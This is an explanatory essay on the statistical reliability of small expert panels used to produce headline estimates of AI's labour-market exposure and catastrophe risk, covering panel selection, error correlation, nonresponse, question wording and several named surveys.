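# How reliable are small expert panels as the basis for large-scale estimates of AI's impact?

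## How a few expert judgments become a population-wide figure

Many of the best-known numbers about artificial intelligence (AI) describe things that nobody has observed. No statistical office can count the jobs that AI could do or speed up if employers chose to use it, and nobody can calculate the frequency of a catastrophe from past records if it has never happened. Researchers therefore ask people who are likely to know about the subject, then use a statistical model, a language model or plain multiplication to extend their answers to a whole economy or the whole world. A seed panel is the group whose judgments such an estimate starts from.

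In May 2025, UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) reported a figure from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, for the share of jobs that AI could affect. The study behind it was *Generative AI and Jobs*, in which Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) estimated that one worker in four worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code. They started with ratings from 1,640 employed people in Poland, who rated tasks from their own line of work. A smaller group of experts reviewed the ratings.

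Probabilities of an AI catastrophe have a similar origin. An often-quoted 5 percent chance of human extinction, or of some equally permanent disempowerment of humanity, is the median (middle) answer from a survey of AI researchers in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,321 answers to that question. That is a decent sample for an opinion poll but a small one for a claim about the future of the species, and the method has to justify the step from one to the other.

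### The chain from panel to figure

Researchers choose a panel, ask it a question and record the answers. They combine the answers, often into a mean or a median, and then extend the judgments from the items or people covered to those not covered. Finally, they weight the results so that an occupation with a million workers counts for more than one with a thousand, which produces the figure that people quote.

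| Step | Share of workers exposed | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 1,640 employed people in Poland and a smaller expert group | 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered this question |
| Question | How far could generative AI automate this task? | How likely is AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment? |
| Answers | 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks | One percentage per person |
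| Combination | Worker ratings, adjusted in the light of the experts' views | Median or mean |
| Extrapolation | A language model scores nearly 30,000 Polish tasks, then the tasks in the international classification of occupations | From respondents to all AI researchers, and from their opinion to the event |
| Weighting | Number of workers in each occupation | None: each answer counts once |
| Final figure | One in four workers | 5 percent |

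Some routine steps in the calculation change the result a great deal. The 1,321 researchers gave a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high answers. Reporting the mean instead of the median more than triples the estimated risk, using the same responses. Weighting has a comparable effect in the ILO study. The exposed share of employment is 11 percent in low-income countries and 34 percent in high-income ones. The occupation scores are the same everywhere, so the whole difference comes from the mix of jobs.

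The last step, putting the figure into words, can also overstate it. A job needs little exposure to count as having "some exposure." Only 3.3 percent of the world's workers are in the ILO's highest exposure category. Gmyrek and colleagues expect AI to change jobs more often than remove them, and UN News included that qualification in the second half of its headline.

### One occupation, five tasks

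Most exposure studies of the United States begin with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, skills and abilities in each occupation. Labour market analysts supplied the first data, and surveys of workers and occupational experts have updated them since. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used a version that lists 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations.

Exposure means how far AI could do or speed up the work in a task or job. Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if access to a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), or to software built on one, would cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. Exposure is not a forecast of job loss. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), adds that exposure does not predict wages, productivity or how likely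 employers are to adopt AI.

A hypothetical occupation, exhibit clerk, has five tasks. A panel member reads each task and records a judgment. A recorded judgment about one item, here a task, is called a label.

| Task | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write loan letters to other museums | A language model alone halves the time | 1 |
| Draft catalogue entries | A language model alone halves the time | 1 |
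| Keep the storage database up to date | Only extra software built on the model halves the time | 0.5 |
| Inspect arriving objects for damage | Not exposed | 0 |
| Pack objects for transport | Not exposed | 0 |

The scores add up to 2.5, and dividing by five tasks gives an exposure of 0.5. The database task gets half a point under the convention that Eloundou and colleagues prefer. Ignoring tasks that need extra software would lower the clerk's score to 0.4, and counting them in full would raise it to 0.6. Eloundou and colleagues also give double weight to the tasks that O\*NET marks as core to an occupation. If the clerk's core tasks are the database, the inspections and the packing, the score drops to 0.375, even though the five labels stay the same.

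The clerk's score has a level, which is the number 0.5 itself, and a rank, which is the clerk's place when all occupations are ordered from least to most exposed. Headline figures usually depend on the level, because they count the workers in occupations at or above some threshold. Eloundou and colleagues reported that about 80 percent of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent in occupations with at least half exposed. Suppose a country has 40,000 exhibit clerks. At 0.5, they all count as workers with at least half their tasks exposed. If the panel changes its mind about the database, the score falls to 0.4 and all 40,000 drop out of that count, though the clerk may have moved only a few places in the ranking.

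Raters can rank jobs in a similar order and still produce very different estimates of how many jobs score above a given threshold. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) had nine language models rate the same 1,100 combinations of task and occupation under the same instructions. The models largely agreed on the order, with a correlation between any two rankings of 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending on the model. A human panel might vary less or more, but the same effect can occur with human raters. Where many jobs score close to the threshold, a slightly stricter rater moves a large part of the workforce across it. BLS publishes only relative categories, built from percentile ranks, and warns that "high" means high compared with other occupations.

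### Three kinds of extrapolation

Exposure studies extrapolate from labelled items to unlabelled ones. The Polish workers rated about a tenth of the tasks in their national classification, and a model predicted the ratings for the rest. Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) used hand labels on 70 of 702 occupations to estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. This method always assumes that items with similar descriptions have similar exposure.

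Extending labels from one level to another can fail even where people have labelled everything. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou and colleagues assigned many of the human labels to general work activities, then applied those labels to the specific tasks under them. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier, who works face to face and handles cash, and an online merchant, who needs only a computer. One label cannot be right for both, as the researchers themselves point out.

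Sometimes the uncovered part of the work is larger than the covered part. Henseke and colleagues used a British survey whose 44 activities account for about a third of working hours, and their index assumes that the other two thirds are similarly exposed to AI. They tested this by measuring how well the index separates workers who report using AI from those who don't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The index scored 0.72, but the score fell to 0.66 when they assumed the missing hours had no exposure and to 0.52 when they assumed full exposure. Assuming similar exposure therefore worked better than assuming either extreme, which is reassuring about how the index ranks workers but leaves the actual exposure of the missing hours fairly uncertain.

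Surveys of experts require two quite different inferences, one of which is from the respondents to all experts. Grace and colleagues contacted 20,066 researchers, and 15 percent of those with working addresses replied. The team looked for differences between the repliers and the rest and found none large enough to change the results much. The 1,321 answers to the extinction question had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If the repliers are typical, sampling theory implies that the mean is uncertain by only about 1.2 points either way.

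The other inference, from opinion to the probability of the event, cannot be justified by sampling theory. A narrow margin around 16.2 percent shows how precisely the survey measured AI researchers' opinions, but not whether those opinions are right, and Grace and colleagues do not treat their respondents' predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. The choice of population alone can change the number substantially. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard University event answered a nearly identical question, and their mean answer beforehand was 50.5 percent. The two means cannot both be the probability of extinction, though part of the gap may come from the answer format, a small change in wording and two more years of AI progress. The audience was also self-selected.

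Models of harm extrapolate a total from values set by experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how often someone sets off a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the damage if it does. Experts supply values where data are lacking, and a simulation turns their ranges into a distribution of yearly harm. The panel can be very small. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method to cyberattacks, a single specialist reviews each baseline model (the version without AI). Multiplication compounds errors in the same direction. If three factors are each 50% too high, the total is more than three times what it should be.

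### Kinds of error

A panel member's answer can miss the truth in several ways, and it pays to keep them apart because they respond to different remedies.

Shared bias is error common to all members of a panel. If nobody on the panel has worked in a museum, and everyone imagines that inspecting an object for damage means a quick look and a written note, they will all overrate how much of the inspection AI could do. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this kind of risk, because their annotators knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations.

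A rater's lean is one person's habitual severity or leniency. A severe rater marks every task a little low, letters and packing alike. Noise is whatever is left over and would come out differently on another day, such as a misread description or a lapse of attention late in a long list. Henseke and colleagues split their ratings along the same lines, which gives a simple sum:

answer = truth + shared bias + rater's lean + noise

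Averaging over a panel of *n* people works on the last two terms only. Write *b* for the shared bias, *s* for the typical size of a lean and *e* for the typical size of the noise. If leans and noise are independent from person to person, the expected squared error of the panel's average is

*b*² + (*s*² + *e*²) / *n*

With invented values of 0.10 for the bias, 0.15 for the lean and 0.20 for the noise, one rater is typically off by 0.27, ten raters by 0.13 and a hundred by just over 0.10. A million would still be off by 0.10, because adding raters doesn't reduce the bias they share. In this example, going from one rater to ten is clearly worth the money, but going from a hundred to a thousand barely reduces the error, and it would help more to find raters who don't share the bias.

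That formula depends heavily on the raters' leans being independent. If all the raters come from one company or one school of thought, they share part of what looks like individual lean, and that shared part belongs under *b*.

Averaging over many items reduces noise but not lean. If one person labels 1,000 tasks, their separate errors nearly cancel, so noise of 0.20 per task shrinks to about 0.006 in the average. Their severity remains in full because it affects every label. A national figure based on thousands of labels from two or three raters can therefore still mostly reflect how strict those raters were.

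Extrapolation error is not part of the sum, because it concerns items or people that the panel never covered. Adding raters for the same 70 occupations would make those 70 labels more reliable but leave the other 632 as dependent on the model as before. Labeling more items, or items that better resemble the ones left out, helps reduce this error. A larger panel is therefore useful here only if the extra raters label new items.

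### Reliability and validity

A procedure is reliable if it would give the same answer again, with other raters of the same sort or on another day, and valid if that answer is right. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid.

Reliability is the easier of the two to measure and improve. If a single rater has reliability *r*, on a scale where 1 means perfect repeatability, the standard Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of *n* raters a reliability of *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The nine language models had a single-rater reliability of 0.75. Averaging three such raters should raise it to 0.90, and averaging nine should raise it to 0.96, the figure Henseke and colleagues report for the full set.

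The 0.96 measures agreement on the order of the items and ignores any constant gap between one rater's level and another's, so it can be that high even though the share of highly exposed jobs ranges from 0.1 to 38 percent. It also doesn't reveal shared bias, because an error that all nine models make looks the same in the statistics as a fact about the job.

Testing whether a panel's exposure scores are valid requires outside evidence, and there is not much yet. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation, calls the scores conjecture rather than measurement because nobody can yet check them against evidence. This is a little too strong. The comparison with workers' reported use of AI is some evidence, and an index of pure guesswork would not have scored 0.72 on it. But this evidence is weaker than it looks because,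 as Henseke and colleagues explain, public talk about AI may influence both groups. It may lead raters to overstate what AI can do for prominent activities such as problem-solving, and may also lead workers to notice and report AI in those activities while overlooking it in a grammar checker. Raters and workers would then agree partly because they had heard the same claims about AI.

Forecasts of the probability of a catastrophe are even harder to check. A century without one would be likely under a forecast of either 5 percent or 0.1 percent, so it would provide little evidence about which forecast was better, even though the first is fifty times the second.

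## Choosing whom to ask and how many

Answering questions about AI's impact often requires knowledge that no single profession has. Labeling the exhibit clerk's inspection task takes an AI researcher's knowledge of what current systems can detect in a photograph and a museum worker's knowledge that the job involves opening a crate, turning the object over and signing for its condition. The ILO study drew on both kinds of knowledge by including workers and expert reviewers.

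Whether cataloguing software would lead museums to employ fewer clerks is a question for economists, because it depends on wages, the price of the software and whether cheaper cataloguing leads museums to lend out more objects. Security specialists and risk analysts are the people to ask about the chance that a cyberattack gets through a series of defences, because they can work out what has to go right for the attacker at each stage. Estimating the probability that something will happen by a given date also takes forecasting skill, which subject knowledge doesn't supply. An expert in machine learning may not know how often the things they call 70 percent likely come true.

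The choice of group can change the answer greatly. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), report a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked four groups how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level. The median answer was 90 percent among people from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 60 percent among people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 55 percent among members of the Greek AI association and 50 percent among the most cited AI authors. These figures are now of historical interest, but a researcher who had surveyed only the AGI conference would have published 90 percent as the view of experts. Even the pooled median of 75 percent depends partly on how many people from each group replied.

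On other questions the groups hardly differ. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 academic economists, 52 AI company employees and policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people selected for a record of accurate probability forecasts) and 401 members of the public about the US economy, according to the technologist Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2026). The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5 percent. Most respondents probably started near the baselines that official and private forecasters publish, typically 2.0 percent for the medium run, and added a little for AI, whereas no such baseline exists for superintelligence. Agreement between groups with different training is better evidence than agreement within one group, but less so if all the groups started from the same baseline.

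People within a group can also disagree more than the groups do with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the survey's experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040 at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less. A panel of five people drawn from such a group could have produced an estimate near either figure. AI agents at OpenAI solved one of the problems in September 2026, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

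### How error falls as the panel grows

A larger panel protects against that kind of bad luck, but only up to a point, which depends on how far the experts make the same mistakes. Suppose that each expert's answer misses the truth by a typical amount *s*, and that the errors of any two experts have correlation *r*. At *r* = 0, one person's error gives no clue to another's. At *r* = 1, everyone makes the same error. (Here *s* covers a person's whole error, where earlier it stood only for their lean.)

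The error of the panel's mean is the sum of the *n* individual errors, divided by *n*. Squaring the sum gives *n* terms in which an error multiplies itself, each worth *s*² on average, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms in which two people's errors multiply each other, each worth *rs*² on average. Dividing by *n*² gives

variance of the mean = [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the panel's mean and the truth. As *n* grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero, leaving *s*²*r*, which corresponds to shared bias in the earlier formula. With a typical individual error of 20 percentage points, the standard errors are as follows.

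| Number of experts | Standard error if *r* = 0 | Standard error if *r* = 0.3 | Independent experts worth as much as the *r* = 0.3 panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 12.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 11.0 | 3.3 |

With *r* = 0.3, the standard error never falls below about 11 points. The last column is *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*], which can't exceed 1/*r*, so a thousand of these experts give little more precision than three independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed more generally in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

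The spread of the answers doesn't show this. In the example, a hundred answers would have a standard deviation of about 17 points. The textbook formula, which divides the standard deviation by the square root of 100, would give a standard error of 1.7 points when the real one is 11.

Estimating *r* requires knowing the true values, so the best evidence comes from fields where people check forecasts against outcomes. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) uses the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey that began in 1968 and has had about 40 participants since 1990. The researchers drew thousands of random groups of each size and measured how well the group averages predicted growth and inflation. The correlation between forecasters' errors was about 0.8 for growth and 0.6 for inflation. For growth one quarter ahead, averaging five forecasters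 instead of relying on one reduced the expected squared error by 16 percent, and averaging fifteen reduced it by 18.5 percent. For inflation the reductions were 34 and 39 percent. Groups of five to ten achieved most of the benefit.

Diebold and colleagues proved that the formula gives the average performance of all groups of a given size even when some pairs of forecasters are more alike than others, as long as *s*² and *r* are suitable averages over the panel. But the best and worst groups of five perform very differently, and nobody can tell beforehand which kind they have, so the proof doesn't mean that any five people will do.

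Their values of *r* are probably too high for a panel that labels tasks, because a recession or an oil shock can make every economic forecaster wrong at once, and nothing quite like that happens to people reading task descriptions. But it isn't safe to assume that *r* is zero. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined all the studies in a large database of expert judgments at the Delft University of Technology. Correlations between experts were more common than correlations among one expert's own answers, and in the studies where correlations were present, models that accounted for them produced better forecasts. For a one-off question such as the chance of an AI catastrophe, nobody can measure *r*, so it makes sense to try several values.

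### More people or different people

Recruiting from a second profession can reduce the error more than adding any number of people from the first. Suppose *r* is 0.3 between members of the same profession and 0.1 between members of different professions. A panel of ten, with five people from each of two professions, then has a standard error of 10.4 points. The standard error of a panel from a single profession never falls below about 11 points, however many people it includes.

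This assumes that both professions are equally accurate. If the second is less accurate, the gain shrinks, and in this example the mixed panel does worse than ten people from the first profession once the second profession's typical error exceeds about 26 points. So there is little reason to add people merely because they are different. They need to know something relevant, and preferably to have learned it in another way. A museum registrar (who looks after the records and movement of objects) would bring such knowledge to the clerk's inspection task, while a tenth language-model researcher would add almost nothing.

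Adding people of the same kind helps when a panel has only two or three members or when most of the error is noise. It also helps when the aim is to learn what a profession believes, because any misconception its members share is then part of the answer.

### Invitations and refusals

A panel's makeup depends on whom researchers invite and who accepts. Inviting everyone who meets a fixed rule, such as having published at certain conferences, at least makes it clear who could have taken part. Snowball sampling, in which participants nominate colleagues, reaches people who aren't on any list, but participants tend to nominate people they know and often agree with, which is likely to raise *r*. An open form lets anyone volunteer, but the response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it.

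People who reply to a survey may differ from those who don't in their views on its subject. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who worry about AI also have a reason to answer a survey about its dangers. Both tendencies would tilt a panel towards people who expect AI to be powerful.

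Nonresponse can leave a survey's result very uncertain. Suppose that 15 percent of the people invited reply, as in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and that 40 percent of them say yes to some question. Those yeses come from 0.15 × 0.40, or 6 percent, of everyone invited. The true share could be anywhere from 6 percent, if all the nonrespondents would have said no, to 6 + 85 = 91 percent, if they would all have said yes. The width of this range equals the share of people who didn't reply, so inviting ten times as many people at the same response rate doesn't narrow it. The median is even less certain, because when fewer than half reply, the missing answers could put it anywhere on the scale.

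The ends of that range are implausible, but narrowing it requires an assumption, which is better stated than left implicit. If the yes share among non-repliers is within 20 points of the share among repliers (between 20 and 60 percent), the true figure is between 23 and 57 percent. Readers who think 20 points is too large or too small can use another number.

Reweighting removes part of the problem. Suppose a survey team invited 500 technical and 500 policy researchers. Fifty technical researchers replied and ten said yes, while a hundred policy researchers replied and fifty said yes. That makes 60 yes answers out of 150, or 40%. Policy researchers were half of those invited but two thirds of those who replied. Weighting the two professions equally, to match the invitations, gives (20% + 50%)/2 = 35%.

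The correction works if the people in each profession who reply resemble those who don't. If people who would say yes were twice as likely to reply as people who would say no, the true share who would say yes among the thousand would be about 22 percent, and weighting by profession could not reveal it. Researchers can only weight by characteristics they know for everyone invited, such as employer, country or number of publications, and they don't know how worried each person is about AI.

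Comparing early and late responders gives some indication of how people who never responded would have answered. If 45 percent of those who answered the first email said yes, but only 30 percent of those who answered after the third reminder did, it is reasonable to suspect that people who never answered would have said yes even less often. This suggests the direction of the bias but is a poor measure of its size, because a late responder may have been on holiday, while someone who never responds may think the subject is nonsense. For the same reason, finding no difference between early and late answers is only mildly reassuring.

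### A panel of 272 AI risk experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on one of the larger expert panels on AI risk, and describes its recruitment in enough detail to show these problems in practice. The panel was a Delphi study, a survey repeated in rounds so that experts can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. The 272 participants came from 37 countries. To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant role, for instance at an AI laboratory, a government AI agency or a policy think tank, or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Most participants met both criteria.

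The team recruited participants through a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, nominations of colleagues by participants, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. It could count invitations only for the database and the nominations, through which it invited 826 people and 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. As many as 109 of the 272 respondents therefore came through routes with no known response rate.

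The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts received histograms of the ratings, the anonymous comments and summaries of those comments. All three rounds were completed by 214 people, or 79 percent.

Experts rated only those of the 24 risks in which they claimed expertise, although everybody saw the full list for a question about their top three concerns. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They spread the points once for a "business as usual" scenario with no additional measures against AI risks, and again for a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective measures. They also rated, on five-point scales, how vulnerable seven types of actor and 14 economic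 sectors were to the risk, and how responsible each type of actor was for addressing it.

Under business as usual, the mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The five risks with the highest mean severity were these:

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
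| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent) also stayed above 10 percent with pragmatic measures in place, and no risk fell below 5 percent. The experts considered AI users and the affected public the most vulnerable groups, and information, national security and finance the most vulnerable sectors. They assigned most of the responsibility to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

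Agreement was strongest at the ends of the scales. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if at least 90 percent of answers lay within one point of the median and most lay exactly on it. Among actor-risk pairs with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81 percent met this test, compared with 14 percent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The difference is real because the one-point window makes the test harder to pass at the end of the scale, where it covers two of the five options, than in the middle, where it covers three.

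The intervals in the table reflect how much the mean would vary with another draw of similar experts, but leave out any error the experts share. The interval for dangerous capabilities implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the experts' errors had a correlation of 0.3, the real standard error under the formula would be roughly 17 points. Nobody knows the right value of *r* here, but the Delphi feedback may well have increased it, since everyone revised their answers after seeing the same histograms and comments. Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

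Letting people rate only their own subjects means that the raters know the subject, but it makes the risks harder to compare. The number of experts ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so the ranking compares answers from 24 overlapping panels. People often choose a subject because it worries them. If cyberattack specialists worry more about their subject than privacy specialists do about theirs, cyberattacks will rank higher for that reason alone.

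Answers to the question about top concerns give some idea of how specialists differ from the whole panel. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, named by 26.8 percent of all experts, about twice the 12.5 percent expected from random choices. Power centralization followed at 23.5 percent. Both also rank high among the specialists. But overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came eighth among the whole panel's concerns and only twentieth in the specialists' severity ratings. The researchers suggest that experts may find risks outside their own field more salient, or may worry about things the severity scale doesn't capture. The two questions are also worded differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise.

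The results can reasonably be read as the views of people who work on AI risk, mostly at universities and research organizations in North America and Europe, and who were willing to complete a long survey. About 79 percent of those who gave a region came from these two continents, and two people came from Africa. Nine worked at frontier AI companies and twelve in government. It would be an overstatement to call the results the view of AI experts in general. If the 163 people from the counted invitations named weapons and cyberattacks as often as the whole panel did, the share among all 826 invited could be anywhere from 5 to 86 percent, depending on how the others would have answered. Saeri and colleagues also note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than their colleagues, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters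 do.

### How well experts know their own group

Researchers with a small or lopsided panel might ask its members what the rest of their profession thinks. Caviola and Saad (2025) tested how well experts can do this in *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of 67 people conducted in February and March 2025. They asked participants for the probability that digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, would exist by 2040. They then asked participants to predict the median answer of the other experts in their own group, and linked part of the payment to accuracy.

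| Group | Participants | Mean prediction of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital-minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI experts underestimated their own group's median by 18 points, and the forecasters overestimated theirs by 15. Four of the five groups predicted a median between 30 and 34 percent, though the actual medians of those four ranged from 15 to 50 percent. Most participants seem to have had a similar idea of what a typical expert thinks and not to have adjusted it much for their own group. The philosophers may have done well partly because their group's median happened to be close to that idea. There were seven forecasters, so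 replacing one or two of them could have moved their median considerably.

Participants did better on a second question of this kind, about the share of citizens who would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one is created. The four expert groups all underestimated their own medians, by 3.6 to 8.4 points.

Another possible explanation for the large misses is that the predictions were reasonable but the sample was unusual. An AI researcher who guessed 32 percent may have been thinking of AI researchers in general, while those who agreed to take a survey on digital minds may have been unusually confident. Caviola and Saad mention this possibility. They also suggest that participants may have thought they had special insight, or that professional pressure may keep people from voicing short timelines, making such views seem rarer than they are. The data can't distinguish between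 these explanations.

The two researchers recruited through digital-minds research groups, academic networks, AI policy organizations and professional contacts, and they expect their sample to contain too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. Most participants reported some connection to effective altruism, the online forum LessWrong or the AI safety community, where people tend to take the idea seriously. This doesn't necessarily make the answers wrong. Such communities may attract people who already hold the view or reinforce it through repetition, but members may also hold it because they have thought about the arguments for longer.

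A small panel's results can be checked against a broader sample. Caviola and Saad cite a survey of 582 AI researchers by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in which the median probability for AI with subjective experience was 25 percent by 2034 and 70 percent by 2100. The 67 experts in the smaller survey gave 20 percent by 2030, 40 percent by 2040 and 65 percent by 2100. The similarity is mild evidence that selection distorted the smaller survey less than its recruitment might suggest. The evidence is only mild because the smaller survey asked a different question, which included brain simulations as well as AI systems and counted only minds whose capacity to be benefited or harmed was at least roughly that of a typical human.

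## Wording the questions and collecting the answers

The same panel can produce very different figures if researchers word the question differently. Researchers have to decide what the experts will judge, what form their answers will take, what counts as a yes, which period the answers cover and what the experts should assume.

### What the experts judge

The quickest method is to ask about whole occupations, as Frey and Osborne did. But a rater who sees only "exhibit clerk" has to imagine the job, and may think of the loan letters and forget the packing. Asking about each task reminds the rater of the packing, but it takes far more labels, and adding up separate tasks ignores the links between them. If the clerk has to open the crate and turn the object over anyway, a program that drafts the condition report saves little time. BLS lists ignoring these links as a limitation of all five exposure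 measures it combines.

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, asked about abilities instead. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. The workers judged whether each of ten AI applications, such as image recognition or translation, was related to each of the 52 abilities in O\*NET. An ability's exposure is the share of workers who said yes, added up over the ten applications. An occupation's exposure is the average exposure of its abilities, weighted by how much the job needs each one. Suppose the shares add up to 5 for written expression and 1 for manual dexterity. A job that needed only these two abilities, and needed written expression three times as much, would score (3 × 5 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 4. If it needed manual dexterity three times as much instead,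 it would score 2.

This method covers every occupation with only 520 pairs of application and ability, and no rater has to know what an exhibit clerk does. Its weakness is that "related" is vague. Image recognition is related to the eyesight the clerk uses to inspect a vase, but that doesn't show whether a camera could find a hairline crack.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, started with AI's capabilities. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) presents indicators that more than 50 experts developed over five years. They cover nine human abilities, from language to manipulation, and the OECD team rates AI's performance in each on a five-level scale. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares AI's capabilities with what an occupation requires and calls the difference a capability gap. A small gap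 means high exposure. If packing a vase required level 4 in manipulation and AI had reached level 2, the gap would be two levels. The measure covers roughly 900 occupations, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026). AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and is furthest from meeting those of jobs that involve complex decisions and understanding other people.

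An expert can check a level of performance against test results more easily than a judgment that two things are related. The OECD can also raise a level when AI improves, without rating any occupation again. But the results depend heavily on nine ratings. If the experts place AI one level too high in language, every occupation that uses language looks more exposed than it is. In a study with thousands of task labels, mistakes tend to cancel out if they are independent.

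### The form of the answer

Yes-or-no answers are quick to give but lose information. Suppose every rater believes that AI could save 40 percent of the time the clerk spends on inspections. If the threshold is half the time, they all say no and the task scores 0, whereas it would score 1 if they all believed the saving was 60 percent. Adding raters doesn't help, because they agree. Lowering the threshold to a quarter would change every no to a yes. A graded answer would record the 40 or the 60, but every level on the scale needs a description, or raters who agree about the saving will choose different levels.

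A fixed list of options may not include what a person believes. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that these were the only options, which is a problem for someone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes. Respondents estimated what share of the panel would later say that the world most resembled each scenario, but the institute first reported the average for rapid progress, 23 percent, as an ordinary probability. Someone certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23 percent chance that everyone will. The institute corrected the wording after the criticism.

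Letting respondents enter any number also allows mistakes. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues excluded 555 answers from 206 people who had given a milestone a lower chance of happening by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible.

Forecasts also depend on the threshold in the question. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports a survey in which experts forecast five levels of AI progress and gave the earliest and least uncertain forecasts for the less extreme levels. A milestone such as "every task" is especially awkward because the answer depends on the hardest task the respondent happens to think of.

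### The period and the conditions

The question "Could AI do this?" means different things to a rater thinking of today's systems and one thinking of systems in 2035. The three theoretical exposure measures that BLS uses assume the AI of mid-2023 or earlier, while the OECD measure is meant to show how AI may affect work over the next five to ten years. A job could therefore score higher on the OECD measure without any disagreement about the job itself.

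Experts also need to know what to assume. When the research group AI Impacts asked about machines that can do every task, it told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. It also told them to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

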